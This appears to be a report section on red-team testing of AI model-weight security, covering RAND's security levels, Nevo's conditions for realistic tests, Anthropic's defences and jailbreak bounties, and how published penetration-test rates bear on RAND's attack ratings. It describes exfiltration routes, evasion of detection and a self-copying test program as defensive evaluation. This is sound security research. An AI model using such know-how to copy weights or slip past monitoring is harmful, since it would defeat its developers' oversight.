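### A data-centre visit and a flaw left open

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) describes a November 2024 visit to a data centre that held AI hardware for a large cloud company. Harris and Harris, who work at Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security, went with former special forces operators and intelligence professionals to assess the site's security. They had permission to enter, so the visit did not test whether they could have got past the guards.

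One operator estimated that an attacker could destroy a key component of such a site for less than $20,000. The site's security lead thought repairs would take at least six months. But that attack would be sabotage, so its cost doesn't indicate how hard it would be to steal weights.

A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris about two flaws that bear more directly on theft. He said one could give users access to the weights of OpenAI's most valuable model. Red-teamers had found the other, which he believed would have let any employee copy weights off the company's servers undetected. He said that security staff and managers had known about both flaws for months without fixing them, and he didn't know whether anyone had fixed them since.

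Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson replied that it was not entirely clear what the claims referred to, but that they "appear outdated" and did not reflect the company's current security. This reply disputes whether the flaws still exist more than whether they ever did.

The account comes from one unnamed person, and Harris and Harris do not describe the red team's goal, its size or how long it worked. If the account is accurate, a single employee could have carried out the whole theft, which would put it within reach of an OC3 insider. The account would also fit the pattern in tests of weapon systems and hospitals, where owners left known weaknesses unfixed.

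Harris and Harris also report that laboratory insiders said states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models, and they conclude that China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading US developers. Confirmed thefts would be stronger evidence than any test, but these claims rest on confidential interviews, and a belief that spies are inside a company isn't evidence that they copied its weights.

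Perrigo reports that the brothers also learned of an attack on a top US technology company's AI data centre in which the attackers stole intellectual property. The stolen property could be weights, source code or something less valuable.

### What Anthropic has described

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the defences the company introduced with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic aimed to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", and directed these measures at non-state attackers. The defences include limits on how fast data can leave its systems and a rule that two people must authorise certain actions. A later Anthropic risk report covers notable controls in an appendix on weight security.

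OC3 includes groups such as organised criminals, so a team of that strength could test Anthropic's claim directly. A list of controls can't replace such a test, as California's voting machines showed.

Anthropic has published some results for a different set of defences, the filters meant to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons. It paid outside researchers to try to get past them, and this and other testing found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how government teams from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and AISI also tested the company's safeguards against misuse. These testers tried to misuse a model through its normal interface, so the results don't show how hard the weights are to steal.

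Anthropic found that the government teams were more effective when it gave them deeper access to its systems. This lesson also applies to tests of weight security, and much of RAND's advice is based on the same reasoning.

| Test or visit | Who carried it out | What they examined | Was the goal to reach the weights? | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre visit, 2024 | Former special forces operators and intelligence professionals | Security of one site | No | Redacted findings and cost estimates |
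| Red-teaming at OpenAI | Unnamed red-teamers | Not stated | Not stated | A former researcher's account of one flaw |
| Anthropic's paid search for jailbreaks, 2025 | Outside researchers | Filters against misuse | No | A short summary of results |
| Government tests of Anthropic's models | CAISI and AISI | Safeguards against misuse | No | Lessons about working together |

It is also unclear how far Anthropic's protections extend to the cloud companies that run its models. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that security at those companies may fall short of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's rules for managing risks from its models. A reply from Anthropic's side objected that the policy doesn't cover the post's scenario, in which a partner's staff steal weights with their executives' approval, and the author disagreed.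 The dispute is about definitions, but it shows why a test has to specify which copies of the weights it covers, because a team that attacks only the developer's own network would learn little about a copy on a partner's servers.

### What RAND asks for at each level

RAND's security benchmarks include more demanding testing at each level. At SL1, the company's own security staff look for flaws at least once a year. At SL2, an accredited outside organisation must review the system and carry out a penetration test before the company considers it secure. The security team also sends staff fake phishing emails.

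SL3 calls for a very capable outside team with substantial funding. The team gets the system's design and code, employee credentials to imitate an insider, and any other access that would help it test other parts of the system. It focuses especially on the software through which people use the weights and the checks on who may use them. RAND also wants continuous penetration testing by the company's own staff and tests of physical security.

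SL4 adds a team with experience of foreign intelligence services and two direct tests of whether weights can get out. In the first, a program inside the protected environment repeatedly tries to copy itself and contact an outside address. In the second, people start at the server that stores the weights and look for a way to get information out. Both tests assume an attacker is already inside, so they can reveal a way out even if no outsider has yet reached the server.

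RAND also asks companies to build independent layers of defence, each of which should protect the weights even if all the others fail. It recommends two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Testers attack each layer separately, and if any one fails, RAND counts the whole system's security as having failed.

Testing each layer separately makes weaknesses much easier to find, even though a thief would have to defeat every layer. Suppose a company has two independent layers of security and a testing team can beat each one 20 percent of the time. The team would beat both only 4 percent of the time, so ten tests of the whole system would have a 34 percent chance of producing at least one success. Ten tests of single layers would have an 89 percent chance.

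Tests of single layers can miss a weakness that the layers share. CISA's teams often took over management software, for example, and a thief who did the same might defeat two layers at once if that software controlled both. A developer therefore also needs some tests of the whole route.

RAND describes its benchmarks as guidance rather than a standard, and its experts disagreed more about the higher levels than the lower ones. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously slow an OC5 operation.

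### How much of the weights must a team copy?

A test team can show that theft is possible without stealing real weights. A developer could put a dummy file beside the weights, with the same protection, and ask the team to copy it out. The file should be large, because monitoring that would catch a bulk copy could miss a small one.

A stolen copy may not need to be as large as the full model to be useful. RAND warns that a thief could reduce the precision of each weight to 4 bits and still have a model that works fairly well. It adds that even a quarter of some models might provide dangerous capabilities. If a developer stores a terabyte of weights at 16 bits each, a 4-bit copy takes up 250 gigabytes, and a quarter of that is about 63 gigabytes.

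CISA's teams sent out a gigabyte of mock data in two of their exercises. A thief would need 63 transfers of that size to copy 63 gigabytes of model weights, so the CISA results don't show whether defenders would notice in time. In a test of a US weapon system, testers took 100 gigabytes, which is more than the size of those weights.

A test should also check whether the limits on outgoing data work. In one of RAND's examples for SL3, a server that holds the weights can send out at most 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, 63 gigabytes would take about 18 years to send, so the protection depends on whether a team can get around the limit, for instance by finding a second connection or an untracked copy of the weights on another server.

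### Standing in for a stronger attacker

Nevo explained his conditions for a useful test in a podcast interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He argued that one badly written line of code can undermine a whole system, so one of the best available checks is to let very good attackers try to take the weights.

His first condition is a talented team, which also needs a lot of time, money and tools. As an example of an inadequate test, he described a company that invites someone to hack it for 30 minutes and then considers itself safe from Russia for five years. The team also needs a mix of skills, because a thief might combine a software flaw with a break-in or a bribed employee, and a team of only software specialists would probably miss such routes.

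A developer could afford to imitate an OC3 operation in full. Ten people working for three months would cost about $290,000 at $60 an hour, the rate for a professional tester in the university study of AI agents. Elite testers would charge more. At the same $60 rate, an OC4 operation with 100 people would cost about $12 million for a year, and OC5 operations are far larger.

To simulate the strongest attackers, Nevo proposes giving the team privileges in place of some of those resources. The team might start with passwords that a capable attacker could probably obtain, or with an explanation of the security system that saves months of study. It might also get a few "zero-day" passes. When the team reaches a system it can't break into, it uses a pass and continues as if it had found a previously unknown flaw.

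Nevo said that if the team succeeds with these privileges, the company can't dismiss the result by arguing that a real attacker would not have had them. The company granted them because it believed a stronger attacker would have something equivalent. This rule is sound as long as the company decides beforehand which attacker each privilege represents.

The number of passes matters because RAND's security levels have different numbers of layers. If one pass defeats one layer, a team with three passes will always beat the two layers of SL3, and the company will learn nothing new from the test. Against the four layers of SL4, the team still has to defeat one layer without a pass. A pass also assumes that a usable flaw exists, which may not be true of very simple hardware. The result is therefore easier to interpret if the team records where it used each pass and how far it got without one.

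The team also needs permission to try many kinds of attack, including physical break-ins and approaches to employees. Nevo accepted that some methods would be immoral. A test can't include real blackmail, for example, but the company can give the team an employee's credentials to see what a blackmailed employee could take.

### "They always get in, but we always detect them"

Nevo had heard organisations defend their security by saying that red teams always got in but were always detected. He replied that clients often judge a red team by how far it gets, so the team has little reason to hide. Its detection rate then measures how often defenders notice intruders who aren't trying hard to hide.

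Suppose a red team can choose between two routes to a company's weights. The noisy route works 80 percent of the time but defenders always notice it, while the quiet route works 30 percent of the time and goes unnoticed. A team paid for each successful break-in will choose the noisy route, and the company will record an 80 percent break-in rate and perfect detection. The company may conclude that its weights are safe, even though a careful thief would steal them undetected 30 percent of the time.

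Nevo therefore wants the red team's pay to depend on success, with an incentive to stay undetected. He also wants the security team to receive no reports of the red team's activity.

A team that moves slowly to avoid attention will get less far in a fixed time, so a short test may make the weights look better protected than they are. Paying testers for success gives them a reason to exaggerate, which makes a clear goal such as the dummy file more important.

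Detection can still be a good defence if it comes soon enough, as it did at the water utility in CISA's 2026 exercise. A company that says it always detects intruders should therefore report whether it stopped them before they copied anything.

Nevo's last condition is that an outside team run the test if a government or the public wants to rely on the result. A company's own employees can find many flaws, but outsiders have little reason to accept their word that the company is secure. The company would also have to say what the outside team tried to reach and whether it succeeded.

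### Does an audit include a break-in?

A promise to bring in outside auditors may not include a test attack on the company. A version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy expected outsiders to check the company's analysis of threats, examine a sample of its controls, and carry out periodic, wide-ranging tests with renowned red-teamers. Only the tests could show whether someone could break in. An auditor who examines controls may confirm that two people approve every copy of the weights without discovering that an attacker can bypass the approval system.

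An outside review of a company's risk report is even less like a break-in test. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a newsletter post about Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, says the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its directors, could have requested an external review but had not. Reviewers could have questioned the company's reasoning about risk, but they would have needed a separate test to find out whether its servers could resist an attack.

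There is also no security standard specifically for AI data centres, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on input from 21 experts. The institute wants a standard that starts with current best practice and develops in phases. Harris and Harris found that data-centre operators usually take their security requirements from customer contracts, so two sites that hold equally valuable weights may have very different protection.

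One proposal is to test early designs on a small scale. A developer could connect eight AI chips to a simulated network, let a team attack them, and fix the weaknesses the team finds before building thousands more. This would be cheaper than rebuilding a finished data centre, although a small prototype can't reproduce the guards, suppliers and staff of a real one.

Regulators require banks and nuclear plants to undergo security tests. In the United States, no federal agency is responsible for analysing new risks to data centres, coordinating with the industry and leading the response to an attack, according to American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026). The think tank attributes this to the industry not being formally designated as critical infrastructure. Designation would bring federal coordination and security standards, but those standards would produce evidence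 about break-ins only if they required a team to attempt one.

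## Which ratings do the test results support, and which do they undercut?

No AI developer appears to have published a test in which an outside team tried to copy its weights, so anyone checking the ratings in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) has to rely on break-ins elsewhere. The table compares the report's scores for ten of its 38 attack vectors with the closest results.

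The last two columns show whether the test results support the scores for a lone professional (OC2) and for a crime syndicate or insider (OC3), the two classes that most test teams resemble. The results support five of these twenty scores, suggest that three are too low, and leave the other twelve untested.

| Attack vector | Scores, OC1 to OC5 | Closest evidence | OC2 | OC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
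| Social engineering | 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 | Phishing links worked in up to 60% of CISA's two-week assessments | Supported | Supported, weakly |
| Flaws with a patch | 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 | Many successes, but no rate for this method alone | Untested | Untested |
| Exposed credentials | 3, 3, 4, 5, 5 | CISA's testers obtained working accounts in up to 94% of assessments | Undercut (too low) | Supported |
| Expanding access | 2, 3, 5, 5, 5 | Coast Guard testers reached domain administrator accounts in 89% of assessments | Supported | Supported |
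| Misconfiguration | 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 | Mistakes in settings or policy helped CISA's covert teams at most or all of five organisations | Undercut (too low) | Undercut (too low) |
| Individual zero-days | 1, 2, 4, 5, 5 | Test teams seldom needed them | Untested | Untested |
| Placing portable devices | 2, 2, 4, 4, 4 | Guards missed about half of smuggled objects, but testers planted no devices | Untested | Untested |
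| Evading physical access control | 1, 1, 1, 3, 5 | Investigators entered staff areas at 8 of 16 hospital sites, but locked doors stopped them at five | Untested (too low for offices) | Untested (too low for offices) |
| Defeating hardware protection | 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 | Small teams compromised three of three voting systems | Untested on modern hardware | Untested on modern hardware |
| Bribery | 1, 1, 4, 4, 5 | Testing rules forbid it | Untested | Untested |

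"Untested" means that no published test gives a success rate for that method, even if teams have used it successfully.

### Where the tests agree with the experts

The 60 percent rate for phishing links is at the lower edge of the range for OC2's score of 4. The rate for OC2 attackers may be a little higher, because they have several weeks and CISA's testers had two. However, not every phished account would bring a thief closer to the weights.

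The evidence for OC3's score of 5 is thinner. CISA's five covert exercises are too few to settle it, so the better argument is that a team's chance of success rises with more time. If a team has a 60 percent chance of succeeding in its first two weeks and, if it fails, the same chance in the next two, it has an 84 percent chance over the four weeks.

For expanding access, the 89 percent figure and OC2's seemingly much lower score of 3 measure different things. The Coast Guard's assessments include a week of testing from inside the network, whereas RAND's score includes the chance of getting in, because RAND counts the attacker's ability to carry out any earlier attacks the method requires. If a lone professional gets in by phishing 60 percent of the time and then takes control 89 percent of the time, the combined chance is 53 percent, which is a 3. That chance would be higher if the attacker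 had other ways in, and lower against better-defended targets than the Coast Guard's.

CISA's covert teams took over the Windows network at all five organisations. They broke into four from outside, but at the water utility they needed an assumed breach, in which the testers are given initial access. Four successes out of five from outside put the OC3 rating on the border between a 4 and a 5.

### Passwords and settings

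An attack can succeed only if the weakness exists, so the highest score in any row shows the minimum share of companies that the experts thought had the weakness. States score 5 for exposed credentials, which means the experts must have believed that more than 80 percent of average technology companies leave usable credentials where a capable attacker can find them. The score of 3 for OC2 then means that a lone professional would often fail to find or use them.

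If CISA's 94 percent success rate with valid accounts is right, the rating of 3, which covers rates up to 60 percent, is too low. That verdict is tentative because clients gave the testers an inside connection, and CISA doesn't say how many of the 135 successes depended on it. If 49 did, the true rate would be 60 percent. The 4 for OC3 is easier to accept because it matches a discounted version of the same figure, and because at three of the five organisations CISA's covert teams used passwords or keys they had found.

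The misconfiguration row is stranger, because the score stays at 3 from OC3 to OC5. The experts apparently thought that a state with $1 billion and several years would do hardly better than a criminal gang. That makes sense only if success is limited by how often a usable mistake exists rather than by the attacker's skill.

Small teams can test that belief, since finding a mistake proves that it exists. CISA's covert teams found one at one organisation in five if only the server that CISA explicitly called misconfigured counts, and at all five if weak cloud settings, old passwords and a leftover web shell also count. RAND's full name for the vector, "Incorrect configuration or security policy implementation", supports the wider count, because old passwords and leftover test tools are failures of policy. If the true rate were 60 percent, the top of the band for a 3, five out of five would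 happen only 8 percent of the time. This is moderate evidence at best, because CISA chose which exercises to publish and almost any successful attack looks like someone's mistake afterwards.

The Coast Guard's figures support the same conclusion. Its testers found default passwords at 94 percent of the organisations they assessed, and leaving a default password in place is a configuration mistake as well as an exposed credential. Misconfiguration is probably easier to exploit than any of the five scores suggests. This applies to the scores for states too, because each class of attacker has the abilities of the classes below it.

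Neither correction would change the security level at which RAND's protective measures start, because amateurs already score above 1 on both vectors. The higher rates do matter for estimating how likely a theft is.

### Does an open door count as access control?

No attacker below OC4 scores above 1 for evading physical access control, but GAO's investigators got into closed areas at eight of the 16 veterans' sites where they tried. If those sites were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval (the range of true success rates consistent with the result) would be 28 to 72 percent, which is entirely above the 20 percent limit for a score of 1.

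The investigators tried only where they saw an opportunity. If they would have failed at the other 14 sites they visited, their success rate would be 8 in 30, or 27 percent. If the true rate were 20 percent, eight or more successes in 30 would happen about a quarter of the time, so the results would provide little evidence against the score.

It weakens further because RAND assumes that the target has the defence in question, and an unlocked, unwatched door is arguably a missing defence rather than one the investigators evaded. The investigators failed at all five sites where a locked door blocked them. Five failures are consistent with a score of 1, but they would also happen 17 percent of the time if the true success rate were 30 percent, and these investigators had not prepared for the buildings.

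The ratings also need to be judged by the type of building. The only physical measure in Nevo and colleagues' SL1 benchmark is to use cloud providers' data centres, and office security first appears at SL2. The rated target therefore keeps its weights in a professionally run data centre, and none of the hospital tests targeted a comparable site. A rating of 1 looks too low for both OC2 and OC3 attacking an office, but the published tests don't settle whether it is too low for a data centre.

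Under RAND's rule, raising the score to 2 would move measures against evasion from SL4 to a lower level. The benchmarks already include some of these measures at SL2, where guards protect the data centre, only authorised people may enter, and the company restricts and logs visitors. The experts evidently wanted basic physical security at SL2, even though their own scores implied that attackers at that level would seldom defeat it.

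### The untested rows

Testers usually stop at the easiest way in, so their results give no separate rate for unpatched software or zero-days. Newer AI models have found flaws in some products, so the OC1 and OC2 scores for zero-days may now be too low, but those products weren't part of a defended company's network.

No published test covers planting a device near servers that hold something valuable. The score of 4 for OC3 probably reflects an insider, who can carry a device past the guards without hiding it, so the finding that guards missed half of the batons in visitors' bags has little bearing on that score.

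The voting-machine result refutes a score of 1 only for badly designed devices. If small teams had at most a 20 percent chance against hardware protection, three successes in three attempts would happen less than 1 percent of the time. But the three makers had made similar mistakes, the teams had weeks of free access, and the machines date from before 2008.

### What a break-in rate says about one step

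The success rate for a whole attack is a minimum for the success rate of each step the attack required. If teams copy a protected file in 60 percent of tests, and every team has to get past the same login check to do it, then teams got past the check in at least 60 percent of tests. The rate for the check may be much higher, since some teams could have passed it and failed later.

The same rate says much less about a step that teams could avoid. If an attacker can try several independent routes, the chance that at least one works is:

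1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃) …

where each p is the chance for one route. Five routes with a 48 percent chance each give a 96 percent chance of getting in. That equals the 26 of 27 networks that Positive Technologies' testers entered from the internet in 2023, so even a rate that high doesn't require any single method to score above 3.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) name these cases in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Steps joined by AND must all succeed. With OR and CHOICE, one successful method is enough, but the attacker can try every method under OR and only one under CHOICE.

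Most penetration tests are OR, because testers who fail on one route can usually try another. A thief may face something closer to CHOICE if the first failure alerts the defenders. With the same five routes, a thief who gets only one try has a 48 percent chance of success instead of 96 percent. Testers who don't need to avoid detection can therefore have a high break-in rate even when a thief who does need to avoid it would have much lower odds.

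### How many tests would settle a score?

GAO's 2024 tests of guards at federal buildings were too few to place the failure rate in a single RAND band. The guards failed 13 of 27 tests, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 31 to 66 percent, and that range overlaps three bands (2, 3 and 4).

Even that interval is valid only if the tests were independent, and GAO ran them at just 14 buildings. If repeat tests at the same building always gave the same result, the effective sample size would be 14, and the interval would widen to about 27 to 73 percent.

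The number of tests needed to estimate a rate within a margin m is roughly:

1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

Estimating a rate near 50 percent to within 10 percentage points takes 96 tests, and estimating it to within 5 points takes 384. If the true rate is 50 percent, the middle of the band for a rating of 3, 96 tests are enough to confirm that rating. If the true rate is 59 percent, 96 tests would not be enough to decide between a 3 and a 4.

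The Bank of England's latest report covers 13 assessments. At 13 a year, 96 assessments would take more than seven years, and both the banks and the attackers would change in that time.

Automated tests are far cheaper. Erdem argues that reporting a single run of an AI attacker is not enough, and that organisations could do 100 runs and publish the success rate with a confidence interval. He cites a cost of $0.30 to $0.60 per run for one automated tool, so 100 runs would cost $30 to $60. In his own experiment, GPT-4o-mini broke into all three services in 56 of 100 runs, a success rate with a confidence interval of about 46 to 65 percent.

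But those 100 runs all attacked the same server. To check one of RAND's ratings, the sample has to consist of different targets.

### Combining a score with a few tests

Few organisations will pay for 96 comparable exercises, so analysts have to combine a small sample with what experts already believe. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends Bayesian networks for this kind of problem. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables whose probabilities analysts can update as new evidence arrives.

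A much simpler calculation illustrates the principle. Evading physical access control has a score of 1, and the middle of that band is 10 percent. If the experts' opinion counts as much as ten tests, it is equivalent to one success in ten. Adding GAO's eight successes in 16 tests gives nine in 26, or 35 percent, which raises the score to 2. Adding only the five locked doors, with no successes, gives one in 15, or 7 percent, and the score stays at 1.

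The choice to count the experts' opinion as equal to ten tests is arbitrary. If it counted as 50 tests, the first calculation would give 20 percent, at the edge of the band. Publishing the weight at least lets others see how much of the answer comes from opinion.

Jackson and colleagues also criticise AI developers for defining dangerous capabilities with yes-or-no cut-offs instead of probabilities. RAND's line between ratings of 1 and 2 has the same weakness. An attack method with a 19 percent chance of success is almost as dangerous as one with a 21 percent chance, but only the second triggers a protective measure.

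### Adjusting for the target

The better defended an organisation is compared with RAND's SL1 company, the stronger the evidence from a break-in there that a score is too low. A failed attempt is stronger evidence that a score is too high when the organisation is poorly defended, because a team that can't get into such a network would probably do no better against SL1.

The infrastructure operator that CISA tested in 2022 had better security than SL1 in some ways, since it kept its sensitive servers on separate networks. CISA's takeover of its Windows network is therefore stronger evidence than a similar result at a military command in 1997.

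Whether the test results support OC2's score for exposed credentials can depend on how much we adjust for clients that fell short of SL1. Suppose three quarters of CISA's clients in 2023 fell short, and the testers obtained a working account at every one of them. To reach 94 percent overall, the testers must have succeeded at about 78 percent of the rest, well above the 40 to 60 percent that the score implies. On the same assumption about the testers' success below SL1, the score would be right only if at least 86 percent of the clients fell short.

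That share is possible, given how many organisations the Coast Guard found using default passwords. But it would be circular to say that a company drops below SL1 whenever someone finds a forgotten password. The experts gave even amateurs a 40 to 60 percent chance of success using exposed credentials against an SL1 company, so they must have assumed that such a company doesn't always follow its password rules.

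### Another estimate of what a gang can do

Murray and colleagues provide a second assessment of OC3. They modelled a gang of about ten people that breaks into small and medium-sized firms, copies their data and encrypts their machines for ransom. They estimated the gang's chance of success at each step without help from AI.

| Step | Most likely chance | Range (5th to 95th percentile) | Nearest RAND score for OC3 |
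|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access through a known flaw | 60% | 25–90% | Flaws with a patch: 4 |
| Running the attackers' code | 50% | 20–90% | – |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% | Expanding access: 5 |
| Moving to other machines | 65% | 50–80% | Expanding access: 5 |
| Getting the data out | 85% | 70–90% | – |

The 60 percent for initial access matches RAND's 4, but the two aren't directly comparable, because Murray and colleagues assume that the gang has already scanned the internet and found a firm with a vulnerable application. RAND's score includes the chance that the chosen company has no such flaw. If half of companies had one, the comparable figure would be 30 percent, which is a 2 on RAND's scale.

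The model's estimates for expanding access are also lower than RAND's. In the model, an attacker has a 46 percent chance of gaining administrator rights and then moving to other machines, compared with more than 80 percent for RAND's OC3. The takeovers in CISA's covert exercises fit RAND's figure better.

The estimates probably differ mostly because they assume different amounts of effort. Murray and colleagues estimate that the gang has roughly a 10 percent chance of technical success per attack. Multiplying their most likely values for every step up to getting the data out, including three that the table omits, gives 8 percent. The gang spends only about five person-days on an average attack and makes around 200 attacks a year. An OC3 operation, as RAND defines it, has ten people working on one target for several months, which is about 650 person-days if it lasts three months.

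If a gang repeated an attack with an 8 percent chance of success 20 times against the same company, and the attempts were independent, it would have an 81 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The 20 attempts would take about 100 person-days. Real attempts are not independent, but the example shows that a low chance of success per attack can be consistent with a high rating for the whole operation.

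The numbers are also estimates rather than test results. Murray and colleagues based them on published statistics and case studies, and had one expert review each model. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions. The numbers' agreement with RAND would be weak confirmation anyway, because Murray and colleagues borrowed RAND's attacker classes and one of them works at RAND.

The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes how the team tried to check its review process. They replaced three estimates with false ones and warned the reviewer that some values might be wrong. In all three cases, the reviewer's comments were closer to the original estimate than to the false one, which random guessing would achieve one time in eight. The result suggests that the experts shared a view of these attacks, but it can't show that the view was correct.

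### Too low, about right, or impossible to check?

The best argument that the scores are too low for small teams starts with the bank tests, in which testers mostly reached crucial systems with less than a sixth of an OC3 operation's labour, at institutions with better security than an average technology company. AI agents have since reduced the effort an attempt takes. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to extort 17 organisations in a month. RAND warned that its own assessments might underestimate the threat, partly because new tools keep making old attacks easier.

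However, testers often get help from their clients, and successes are more likely than failures to become public. The criminal's 17 victims came from a scan of thousands of internet connections, so the success rate per target may have been very low.

Someone who thinks the scores are about right can point to the rows with the best data, social engineering and expanding access, where the results fall in or next to the predicted band once they are adjusted for the foothold. The experts also agreed most about the three weaker classes. High break-in rates don't contradict the scores, because several moderately likely routes together make a break-in very likely.

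The wide bands weaken this argument. Someone picking scores at random would land within one band of the correct answer 52 percent of the time. Five supported scores out of twenty are therefore modest evidence of skill, especially since the adjustments were made after the results were known.

The most sceptical view is that tests can't check the ratings at all, because the two don't estimate comparable quantities, as Chouldechova and colleagues require for comparing success rates. RAND's ratings concern a willing thief who gets closer to the weights of an SL1 technology company, while in published tests authorised teams pursue other goals, mostly at government agencies, banks and hospitals.

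This standard is too demanding for a rough check, because strictly applied it rules out every comparison in the table, even when we know whether a difference made the attack harder or easier. CISA's 2022 team faced stronger defences than SL1 and had no more time than an OC3 attacker, so differences in defences and time are no reason to dismiss its takeover of the Windows network. The sceptic is right about bribery, hardware protection and data-centre doors, where no test is close to comparable. The argument that the scores are too low is the most convincing of the three for misconfiguration and, less clearly, for exposed credentials.

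### Why the scores for states stay out of reach

No published test has used 100 people for a year, let alone 1,000 people with $1 billion. A smaller team's success can show that a state's score is too low, since a state can do whatever the smaller team did. But OC5 already has the maximum score of 5 in seven of the ten rows. A smaller team's failure can't show that a state's score is too high, because the state might have succeeded with its extra people, time or secret tools.

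Evasion of physical access control shows how large the gap is. The score rises from 1 for OC3 to 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. Those increases depend on resources that test teams don't have, such as a state's help with false identities or access it has built up over decades. Even if GAO's investigators failed every physical access test, that would not undercut the score of 5 for OC5.

Public records of real attacks probably make states look less capable than they are, because they cover only the attacks that defenders caught. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. RAND adds that most intrusions by top state groups last for years before anyone discovers them.

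Some governments could calculate a success rate from their own records. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, enough to estimate the rate within about 10 percentage points if the targets were comparable. These governments have strong reasons to keep the result secret, so outsiders have only expert opinion for the two classes on which RAND's experts agreed least.
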